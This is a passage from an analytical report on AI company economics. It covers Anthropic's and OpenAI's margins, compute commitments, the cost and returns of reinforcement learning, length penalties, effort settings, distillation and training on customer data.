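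The margin on serving depends heavily on how Anthropic splits its chips between the two uses. The table shows the third-quarter margin for several possible splits, after deducting compute but no other direct costs.

| Share of compute used for serving | Cost of that compute | Revenue left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.9 billion | 42% |
| 75% | $7.4 billion | 56% |
| 50% | $4.9 billion | 71% |
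| 25% | $2.5 billion | 85% |

After the filing, Palazzolo wrote about an 85% margin in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If this is the margin on serving, and it also held in the third quarter, only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute went to customers.

The first row gives a minimum for Anthropic's margin after the compute costs of serving customers, without requiring the split between training and serving. Even if all its compute had gone to serving customers, revenue would have exceeded the compute bill by 42% of revenue in the third quarter and 52% in the second. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had inferred a second-quarter gross margin of about 44% from data on compute. That estimate now looks too low, unless other direct costs took at least 8% of revenue.

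Other costs might have turned Anthropic's 42% surplus into a loss, but they would have had to be very large. Lorica reports that cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half. If Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the marketplace's cut as an expense elsewhere in its accounts, the minimum estimate of its surplus overstates what it keeps. Anthropic also has to pay for customer support and payment processing.

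The floor is an average over all of Anthropic's products, so the company may still lose money on particular models, free users or its heaviest subscribers. The floor doesn't apply to OpenAI, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Luna sells for less than it costs to serve.

#### The case that companies sell below cost

The writer Ed Zitron has argued for more than a year that AI companies charge customers less than it costs to serve them. His best evidence is a set of bills from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. He found in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* that from January to September 2025, Anthropic's bills from this one supplier came to between 88% and 227% of its monthly revenue. He concluded that costs rise in line with revenue, so growth can't make the business profitable.

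The prospectus supports his claim about the level of costs in 2025. In those nine months Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute, or 172% of its $2.5 billion revenue. Some of that money went to training, however, and a company can spend more than its revenue on training while making a profit on every answer.

In May 2026, the press reported that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter. Zitron argued in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026) that the profit came from a temporary discount on computing capacity and would disappear when the discount ended. Anthropic had agreed to rent the capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June. Zitron also suggested that Anthropic might have booked customers' prepayments early or cut back on training. He cited a report that serving had cost Anthropic 23% more than it expected. Muppidi reported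 in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI had missed its forecast too.

Part of this prediction came true, since the operating profit disappeared in the third quarter. The discount may well have been large enough to matter. The full fee for two months would have been $2.5 billion, so a 39% discount would account for the entire second-quarter profit of $974 million. If the discount was about $1.2 billion, revenue per dollar of compute at full rates was the same in the second and third quarters.

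The change from the second to the third quarter also supports Zitron's argument. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs rose by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Between the first and second quarters, compute costs rose by only about 32 cents per extra dollar. If 80 cents were typical, little of each extra dollar would be left for salaries and other expenses.

His claim that costs rise in line with revenue does not hold over a longer period. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on compute was 4.3 times as high. If that spending had grown as fast as revenue, it would have been $57 billion instead of $18.8 billion. Compute fell from about 72% of revenue in the first quarter to 58% in the third, even though the reduced SpaceX fee had ended and Anthropic was paying extra for short-term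 capacity.

Zitron also doubted the revenue figures. In March, Anthropic's finance chief had said under oath that the company had brought in more than $5 billion "to date", which seemed inconsistent with reported revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter alone. The statement probably covered only completed years. The prospectus gives revenue of $41 million for 2023 and $4.6 billion for 2025, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, which implies about $380 million in 2024. Those three years add up to almost exactly $5 billion.

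The analyst Evans (2026) considered pricing and margins in the industry far from settled, but thought it clear by the summer that "inference itself has positive gross margins". Anthropic's company-wide accounts support that conclusion.

Critics could still argue that customers pay less than the full cost of an answer, even if Anthropic makes a profit. Anthropic's costs are the prices its suppliers charge, and some of those suppliers, including Amazon and Google, also own part of it. DeLong, commenting on the July forecast of a large profit, attributed it partly to an arrangement in which "everyone else owns the iron and Anthropic takes the margin". If chip owners rented out their chips for less than the chips cost over their working lives, the loss would appear in their accounts rather than Anthropic's. The premium on short-term compute suggests that chip owners weren't short of customers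 in the third quarter, which makes such losses less likely for now.

#### Estimates from hardware

An engineer can also estimate the cost of serving directly, without a company's accounts. The chips cost a certain amount per hour and produce a certain number of tokens per hour, so

cost per million tokens = (number of chips × hourly cost per chip) ÷ millions of tokens per hour.

The number of tokens the chips produce in practice is hard to know. It depends on the model's size, how many requests the chips process together and how long they sit idle. Halving the time the chips are busy doubles the company's cost per token.

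In early 2025, DeepSeek published cost figures in an overview of the system that ran its V3 and R1 models. Over 24 hours, the service used an average of 226.75 machines with eight Nvidia H800 chips each. DeepSeek assumed a rental cost of $2 per chip per hour, so the day cost 226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072.

On the same day, the system processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek calculated what it would have earned if it had charged R1's prices for every token.

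| Type of token | Billions of tokens | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | about $48,000 |
| Fresh input | 266 | $0.55 | about $146,000 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | about $368,000 |
| Total | 776 | – | about $562,000 |

The theoretical profit was about $475,000, a markup of 545% on cost. Most companies would state this as a gross margin, which would be about 85% of revenue.

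DeepSeek said that its real revenue was substantially lower because its website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and API customers got discounts at night. At V3's prices per million tokens ($0.07 for cached input, $0.27 for other input and $1.10 for output), the day's tokens would have brought in about $281,000, half the theoretical amount. If customers had paid those prices for only 31% of the tokens and used the rest for free, DeepSeek would just have covered the cost of the chips. Its real margin could therefore have been near zero, despite the theoretical margin of 545%.

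DeepSeek's cost estimate was also favourable because it counted only the machines the service was using. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved the others to research and training. A company that had to keep the peak number of 278 machines available to customers all day would have spent about $107,000, 23% more than the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the cost of staff, research and training.

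These prices are long out of date, but the method still works, and it shows that a well-run service can produce tokens very cheaply. The method is much harder to apply to Claude or GPT-6 because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the size of their models or how busy their chips are. An outsider has to guess both, and if each guess is off by a factor of two, the cost estimate can be off by a factor of four.

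### Does a model repay its development?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in August 2025 on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that a company can lose more money every year even if each of its models is profitable. He suggested treating each model as a separate business. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also trains a $1 billion model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it trains a $10 billion model.

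| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

In Amodei's example, each model earns twice its training cost, but the next model costs ten times as much to train, so the company's losses grow as fast as its spending. In general, if each model earns *r* times its development cost, after paying for serving, and costs *g* times as much as the last, the company makes a profit only when *r* is greater than *g*. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate the losses would be smaller, but a company whose models earned twice their cost would still lose money.

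The example leaves out serving costs, as Amodei acknowledged. If serving takes half of revenue, each model only breaks even. The example also counts training as the only development cost, omitting failed experiments and most researchers' pay.

A deeper disagreement is over whether Anthropic has to keep training new models. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A company whose products become outdated that quickly has to keep replacing them to hold on to its customers. The next model is then partly an ordinary cost of staying in business, and the company can never take out the profit on the current one. If Anthropic could instead stop training and go on selling its current models, spending on a successor would be an investment, and a loss in the meantime would be no cause for alarm.

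#### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

Epoch AI tested the argument on OpenAI in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). It looked at the roughly four months from August to December 2025 when GPT-5 and its update, GPT-5.1, were OpenAI's leading models. Since OpenAI doesn't report revenue by model, Epoch counted all of the company's revenue in that period, and estimated the costs mostly from press reports and company statements.

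By one estimate, OpenAI had revenue of about $6.1 billion and spent about $3.2 billion on compute to serve its models. That left a gross profit of $2.9 billion, a margin of 48%. Subtracting staff, sales, marketing and administration costs gives an estimated loss of about $0.7 billion. OpenAI had also spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch, well above the $2.9 billion gross profit.

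On these estimates, answers sold for more than they cost to serve, but a successor replaced the model before those profits had covered its development cost. Covering it would have taken about seven months at the same rate, even ignoring the other operating costs.

The $5 billion figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It includes research for other products and later models, which overstates GPT-5's cost, but excludes older research that GPT-5 relied on, which understates it. GPT-5's successors benefited from the same work and presumably earned back some of its cost. The study is good evidence against the claim that every model pays for itself while it is the leading one, but weaker evidence against the claim that a series of models does so.

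#### A test with Anthropic's accounts

Adding up several years avoids having to assign costs to particular models. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned about $2.0 billion. Tully reports that it collected 67 cents for every dollar of infrastructure costs, which implies that it spent about $3.0 billion that quarter and about $7.4 billion on compute in the whole of 2025. From January 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic earned $37.8 billion and spent about $26.2 billion on compute.

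The company's sales in those 21 months covered all the compute it used, including training for models it had not yet released, with about $11.6 billion left over. This is better than Amodei's argument requires, since he allows for losses on the next model. Nearly all of the improvement came in 2026, when revenue grew much faster than compute costs.

This isn't a full recovery, because compute is only one of the costs. Dina reports that Anthropic's net loss in 2025 was $42 billion, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The remaining $8 billion and this year's operating loss together come to roughly $9 billion. Some of that was shares and donations rather than cash, but the company as a whole had not yet earned back what it had spent since the start of 2025.

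Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that profits come and go because a company has to order compute long before it knows how much it will sell. If demand is higher than expected, customers use chips that would otherwise have gone to research, and the company makes a profit. If demand is lower, it has paid for too many chips and makes a loss. Anthropic's second quarter fits this account well. Its third fits less well, because the company rented more chips at short notice and made a loss while short of capacity.

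### Does the company make a profit?

OpenAI is much further from a profit than Anthropic. It has not published a prospectus, and its figures come from sources of varying quality. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public through Zitron's reporting, which the *Financial Times* verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The first-quarter figures come from press reports collected in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

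| Period | OpenAI's results | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Revenue of $13.07 billion, operating loss of $20.92 billion, net loss of $60.4 billion | Audited, obtained by a reporter |
| End of 2025 | Annualised revenue above $20 billion | Stated by the company |
| First quarter of 2026 | Revenue of about $5.7 billion, operating margin of about −122% | Reported by the press |

Annualised revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so at a fast-growing company it is far higher than revenue over the past year. This is why OpenAI could report annualised revenue of more than $20 billion for 2025 when its audited revenue was $13 billion.

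OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, or $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. About half went to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and a major supplier of its compute. OpenAI's reported operating loss in the first quarter was 122% of its revenue, which implies a loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was 35% of its revenue.

Despite a loss of this size, OpenAI may still charge more for answers than they cost to produce. Sam Altman told reporters in August 2025 that the company was profitable on inference and would be profitable overall if it didn't have to pay for training. Epoch AI's estimate of a 48% gross margin is consistent with the first claim, but Epoch also found a small loss even before research costs, which doesn't clearly fit the second. OpenAI also serves far more free users than Anthropic, and more than a billion people were using ChatGPT every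 week by August 2026.

#### Commitments to buy compute

Anthropic's future profits depend on contracts it has already signed. By early November it had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that about half of this spending falls before 2031 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the commitments include termination rights or take effect only if certain conditions are met, such as a partner finding finance for a data centre. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70%, by value, of seven large agreements worth $630 billion in total.

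The first $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months to September 2027. That averages $17.5 billion a quarter, 77% more than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $120 billion in revenue over those 12 months. Sacra estimates that its annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, so revenue would have to average 50% more than that. The comparison is rough, because some payments may be for equipment that Anthropic will use for years, and it may rent capacity that it hasn't yet ordered.

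Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the company's commitments are fixed but its customers can leave. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about a fifth of the payments it owes over the next year. Usage charges, which customers can reduce from one day to the next, made up 79% of its revenue. Business spending on tokens had already stopped growing for part of the summer.

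Anthropic can survive a bad year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Together, these sums would cover the commitments due in the first 12 months about three times over, but only about half of those due before 2031.

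The contracts could also push prices down. If demand falls short, Anthropic will still have to pay for idle chips, so it will have a strong reason to cut prices until the chips are in use, even if the revenue doesn't cover the contracts. If several companies have overestimated demand, they will all have a strong reason to cut prices at the same time.

In the third quarter, Anthropic had to rent extra chips at a premium, so each additional token cost more to serve than the average one. That was a reason to raise prices or limit use, but Anthropic cut the price of Fable's cached tokens and released a lower-priced Opus that September. The new Opus cost less to serve, and Anthropic expected to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. It was also becoming less competitive with OpenAI on price, and may have preferred a quarterly loss to losing customers it would need once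 the new data centres opened.

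## What reinforcement learning costs and how it changes token use

Anthropic reports training and serving as a single compute bill. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to separate, because it consists mostly of generating text, as serving does. It is a fixed cost, but it also affects the marginal cost of each answer by influencing how many tokens the finished model writes.

### One round of training

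When a model trains on mathematics, for example, it receives a batch of problems in each round and writes several attempts at each one. A program checks the answers and scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The software then subtracts the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The software uses these values to update the model, making the tokens in correct attempts more probable and the tokens in wrong ones less probable. The next round needs new attempts because the model has changed.

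If all 16 attempts are correct, or all are wrong, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, even though the attempts took just as much compute to generate. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) calls such groups degenerate, and much of the research it surveys tries to avoid spending compute on them.

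The standard setup in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 48 problems per round, with 16 attempts at each and up to 14,336 tokens per attempt. One round could therefore use up to 11 million tokens, and the longest run had 7,400 rounds.

In reinforcement learning, as in serving, the model writes each attempt one token at a time, which uses less of the chips' capacity than pretraining does. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers use 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical capacity in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same arithmetic takes twice as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

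Generation usually takes most of the time in a round. Gholipour and colleagues cite studies in which it took 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time, but in their own measurements it took 49%, rising to 58% with longer outputs. In a test in *TAILROLL* (2026), it took 1,946 of 3,135 seconds, or 62%. Scoring is often quick, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats scoring time as negligible, but scoring can take much longer if it involves running software tests or having another model judge the work.

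The longest attempts can delay a whole round of training, since the update has to wait for them while other chips sit idle. TAILROLL's method for handling these attempts shortened a round by 22%. A developer can also run generation and updating at the same time, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly outdated version of itself. Khatri and colleagues found that a well-designed system of this kind reached about the same final performance with less computing.

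Training and serving use the same software to generate text, so a saving in one can reduce the cost of the other. If generation makes up 70% of the cost of a training round and its cost falls by 30%, the round costs 21% less. The chips are also partly interchangeable. DeepSeek, for example, switches chips from serving to training at night.

### The share of training spending

Companies seldom disclose how much they spend on reinforcement learning, and the available figures range from a few per cent of training compute to more than half. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain it. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed when calculating its serving costs, that comes to $200,000.

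The share then grew fast. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 appeared to show as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That November, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to the same point.

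The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and builds its Composer models on other developers' open-weight models. According to Digital Applied, a marketing firm, Cursor used more computing to train Composer 1.5 after pretraining than had been used to pretrain the base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports, based on Cursor's launch graphic, that about 85% of the total computing for Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training. That would be almost six times as much as the base model took, but it includes further pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning.

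Cursor didn't have to pay for the other 15%, because Moonshot had published the parameters of the base model, Kimi K2.5. This helps explain how Cursor could sell Composer 2.5 for $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, the prices given in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. GPT-5.5 cost ten times as much for input and twelve times as much for output.

Besides computing, reinforcement learning requires spending on environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and ways to score them. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic's compute bill for the 12 months to September 2026 was about $22 billion, so the environments would have added around 5% to it.

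### What more training buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how a model's score improves with reinforcement learning. They fitted the curve

*R* − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*_mid ÷ *C*)^*B*),

where *R*₀ is the score at the start, *R* the score after an amount of computing *C*, and *A* the ceiling that the score approaches. *C*_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises.

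Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, *C*_mid is 5,000 chip-hours and *B* is 1. It reaches 40% after 5,000 chip-hours, 52% after 20,000 and 58% after 100,000. The last 80,000 chip-hours add only 6 points, compared with 20 from the first 5,000.

In the largest experiment, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. A company that can forecast scores this way can abandon a poor method early, which lowers the fixed cost of finding a good one.

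Some changes raised the highest score the model could reach, while others only helped it get there sooner. More precise arithmetic in the last layer raised that limit from 52% to 61% in one comparison. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one after a sixth as much reinforcement learning, although it would cost more to serve. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but eventually led to a higher score. A company that raised the token limit this way would get a better model, but each answer could cost more.

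The best number of attempts per problem also depends on how much computing is available. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 chip-hours to study three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With little computing, making few attempts and updating the model often worked best. With more, the best number rose, levelling off at 512 on the easier problems. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts made almost no difference, but they tested only 8 to 32 per problem and kept the total per round fixed.

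Hard problems need many attempts because few succeed. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, it has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 512. A company that wants its model to solve problems it can barely solve now therefore has to pay for many failed attempts.

Both studies mainly used problems with short answers that a program can check. An agent's attempt at a programming task can take hours and involve hundreds of tool calls, so each failed attempt costs far more to run. The curves may have a similar shape for such tasks, but these experiments can't establish that.

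### Do the gains depend on longer answers?

Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making long answers useful. He had argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that longer reasoning accounted for most of the recent gains. One of his examples compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its predecessor. Training improved its score somewhat at the same length, but most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long. The company pays for the training once, while the extra tokens make every answer cost more.

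Ord then used a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1 to compare using more computing for reinforcement learning with using more for each answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much computing per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since that gain is about half as large, going from 20% to 80% would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training. By the same rule, ten times as much training raises the score about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer (the square root of 10). Ord found that this roughly matched the step from o1 to o3, since o3 needed about a third as many tokens for the same score.

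Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap while it made up a small share of the training cost. Raising spending on it from 1% to 10% of the pretraining cost increases the total training cost by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in spending on it makes training 5.5 times as expensive.

Whether more reinforcement learning saves money also depends on how much the company spends on serving the model. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on pretraining and raises its reinforcement learning budget from $10 million to $100 million. By Ord's rule, it can then match its old accuracy with a third of the tokens. It recovers the extra $90 million once it has served answers that would otherwise have cost $135 million. Raising the budget from $1 billion to $10 billion also cuts tokens by two-thirds, but the company recovers the extra $9 billion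 only after serving answers that would otherwise have cost $13.5 billion. Few companies could serve that much before replacing the model.

Ord concluded that companies could afford perhaps one or two more tenfold increases. After that, progress would have to come from longer answers, whose costs "can't be made up in volume".

Jean-Stanislas Denain's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), agrees that the newest abilities tend to need long, expensive answers but argues that the expense doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Denain estimates that such costs generally fall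 very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

Denain also doubted Ord's 10,000-fold figure. Ord had estimated slopes from a few points on charts, some of which had no numbers on the computing axis. Better training methods can also change the slope. Denain noted that Khatri and colleagues' method had more than twice the slope of an older one. If OpenAI improved its own method by that much, a tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning would help as much as a tenfold increase for longer answers. But Khatri and colleagues worked at a far smaller scale than OpenAI, so the improvement might not carry over.

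Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises another objection. An agent that does ten hours of work will use more tokens than one that does an hour of work, just as a person would charge more. If both tasks cost a tenth of what a human would be paid for them, the longer one costs more but is equally good value. Ord's concern applies when a model needs more tokens relative to the human cost of the same task. According to the post, this kind of increase probably explains some of the gains of 2025, such as those in olympiad mathematics, but not most of them.

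Progress hasn't slowed in the year since Ord wrote. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the top score on its capability index had risen steadily by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The index can't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from the effects of better pretraining or longer answers, so it doesn't show whose estimate of the returns is right.

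Ord and Denain mostly describe different customers when they discuss costs. Ord's argument fits a customer who always uses the newest models, which Gundlach and colleagues found weren't getting cheaper to run. Denain's argument fits a customer who can wait for costs to fall.

### Rewarding shorter answers

Training on correctness alone favours a longer attempt whenever the extra length raises accuracy, however slightly. A developer can discourage this by charging for tokens in the reward:

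reward = correctness − *λ* × tokens.

In the hypothetical example below, *λ* is the charge per 1,000 tokens, and customers pay $20 per million output tokens.

| Tokens per answer | Accuracy | Reward, *λ* = 0 | Reward, *λ* = 0.01 | Reward, *λ* = 0.02 | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | $0.04 |
| 4,000 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | $0.08 |
| 8,000 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.60 | $0.16 |
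| 16,000 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.47 | $0.32 |

Without a length penalty, reward is highest at 16,000 tokens. With the penalty weight *λ* at 0.01, it is highest at 8,000 tokens, which halves the cost and lowers accuracy by three points. With *λ* at 0.02, it is highest at 4,000 tokens.

The best *λ* for a customer is the price of 1,000 tokens divided by the value of a correct answer. Here 1,000 tokens cost $0.02, so a *λ* of 0.01 suits someone who values a correct answer at $2. Someone who values it at $20 would want a *λ* of 0.001 and the full 16,000 tokens, so a single penalty can't suit both customers.

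Some training methods unintentionally favour longer answers. One common formula divides the effect of each attempt by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets, so training discourages long wrong answers less. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes removing this division because it introduced a bias.

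Cursor also wanted quick answers to easy requests without cutting hard ones short. It used the penalty

((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) ÷ (*k*(1 − *q*)),

where *x* combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and *k* and *q* set the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first unit of effort costs 0.83 and the hundredth costs about 0.10. An unnecessary step therefore matters much more in a short task than in a long one. Cursor found that such penalties taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once.

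Khatri and colleagues found that a length penalty mainly affected how efficiently the model learned and barely changed the best performance it could reach. Results from finished models show that large token savings are possible at the same accuracy. Token use fell by about two-thirds from o1 to o3 and by 88% between the two models in Denain's FrontierMath comparison. Those models differed in many other ways, so the training reward can't explain all of the savings.

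A company can also pass on such savings without changing its prices. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*, Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.3 used about 25% fewer tokens than version 1.2 in internal tests and had the same standard prices. If the mix of tokens and the quality of the work stayed the same, customers' bills would also fall by about 25%.

### Effort settings

Customers who value accuracy differently can pick different effort settings. Muse Spark 1.1 has six, from "none" to "xhigh", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. A developer could create these settings by training one model with a different *λ* for each setting, or by cutting off the model's reasoning at a limit. Khatri and colleagues cut off reasoning during training by inserting a sentence to tell the model that time was up and it should give its final answer.

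Extra effort brings diminishing returns. If 100 times as many tokens raise a score from 20% to 80%, as in Ord's examples, each doubling adds about 9 points. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds half the time, for an average of $2 per success. Doubling the tokens raises the cost per attempt to $2 and the success rate to 59%, so each success costs an average of $3.39. The extra spending is worthwhile if each failure also wastes at least $5 of someone's time. If the customer can easily spot failures and try again, the lower effort setting is cheaper.

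Effort settings are a form of versioning that needs only one model. A customer who wants a better answer pays for more tokens at the same price per token. Unlike the small model in the earlier example with programmers and casual users, a low setting is also available to customers who normally pay for the strongest model. A programmer can use high effort for a difficult bug and low effort for a routine change, so the company has more trouble charging that programmer a high price for everything.

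### Moving abilities into a smaller model

Distillation can recover its cost quickly. Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens to run and a small one costs $1. The company spends $500,000 having the large model write 50 billion tokens of worked solutions, and $1.5 million training the small model to imitate them. Using the small model then saves $9 per million tokens, so the company recovers the $2 million after serving about 222 billion tokens, or in just over two days at 100 billion tokens a day.

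The small model also gets much more guidance from imitation than it would from reinforcement learning. A score of right or wrong gives it one piece of feedback on a 10,000-token attempt, whereas a worked solution of that length gives it 10,000 tokens to predict. Ord estimates that a model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing from reinforcement learning as from next-token prediction. It can therefore make sense to use reinforcement learning once, on a large model, and then train the small model to imitate the solutions it finds.

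A rival can make the same calculation. If the large model sells for $40 per million output tokens, the rival can buy 50 billion tokens for $2 million, which might be a thousandth of what the model cost to develop. The developer can't charge the rival more without knowing which customer it is. Hiding the model's reasoning offers some protection, since the rival then sees only the final answers.

Denain warns that heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so falling costs on benchmarks may overstate the savings on real work. He also expects that a model below some size can't be a capable general agent, no matter how good the model it was distilled from.

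A company can also use distillation to speed up a model without replacing it. Cursor trained extra layers of Composer 2 to predict what the main model would write next. These layers propose several tokens, and the main model checks them together in one pass, so an answer takes fewer passes of the main model, which are the expensive part.

### Customers as a source of training data

Meta openly offers lower prices in exchange for training data. According to Meta's *Models*, the Standard and Contributor tiers of Muse Spark 1.2 run the same version of the model, but only Contributor customers let Meta train future models on their prompts and the model's answers. The table shows LiteLLM's listed prices for version 1.3 in dollars per million tokens. The last row applies them to the agent session from the start of this report, with 97% cached reads.

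| | Standard | Contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $1.25 | $0.10 |
| Cached input | $0.15 | $0.002 |
| Output | $4.25 | $0.20 |
| Requests per minute | 3,000 | 100 |
| One-million-token agent session | $0.213 | $0.006 |

The session is about 36 times cheaper on the Contributor tier. This difference is bigger than for fresh input or output because cached reads have the steepest discount. Vercel warns that an agent can read terminal output and neighbouring folders, so the customer may share more with Meta than they intend, including material the developer never typed.

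If every Contributor customer would otherwise have paid the Standard price, the difference between the two prices would reveal the value of the data, as the investor Tunguz argues. Meta would then be giving up about $207,000 for the data over a trillion tokens of agent sessions. But hobbyists and small firms might not have bought at that price. If serving costs $0.05 per million tokens, which is only a guess, Meta would lose about $44,000 serving them the same trillion tokens, and the data and any future business would need to be worth only that much for Meta to break even.

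Versioning could also explain much of the gap. Large firms with confidential code will pay to keep it private and need more than 100 requests a minute, so Meta can charge everyone else very little without losing the large firms' business. Meta describes the discounted tier as a way to lower "the barrier to entry" for developers who want to experiment. The discount shows that Meta expects some benefit from these customers, but not how much of that benefit comes from their data.

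#### Learning from what users accept

Better evidence comes from companies that have trained on their users' behaviour and measured the result. Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

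0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so it pays to make one only when *p* is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of them in proportion. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28), with far fewer interruptions.

The method works only with fresh data, because each update changes the model and so the suggestions it makes. Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their responses, which takes up to two hours, before it can train the next. A rival can't buy an archive of old suggestions and train on that instead. A company that trains this way needs a steady stream of users, so it has a reason to keep its price low even after it has collected a lot of data.

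Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that in comparisons with real users of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, but the company can repeat the process many times.

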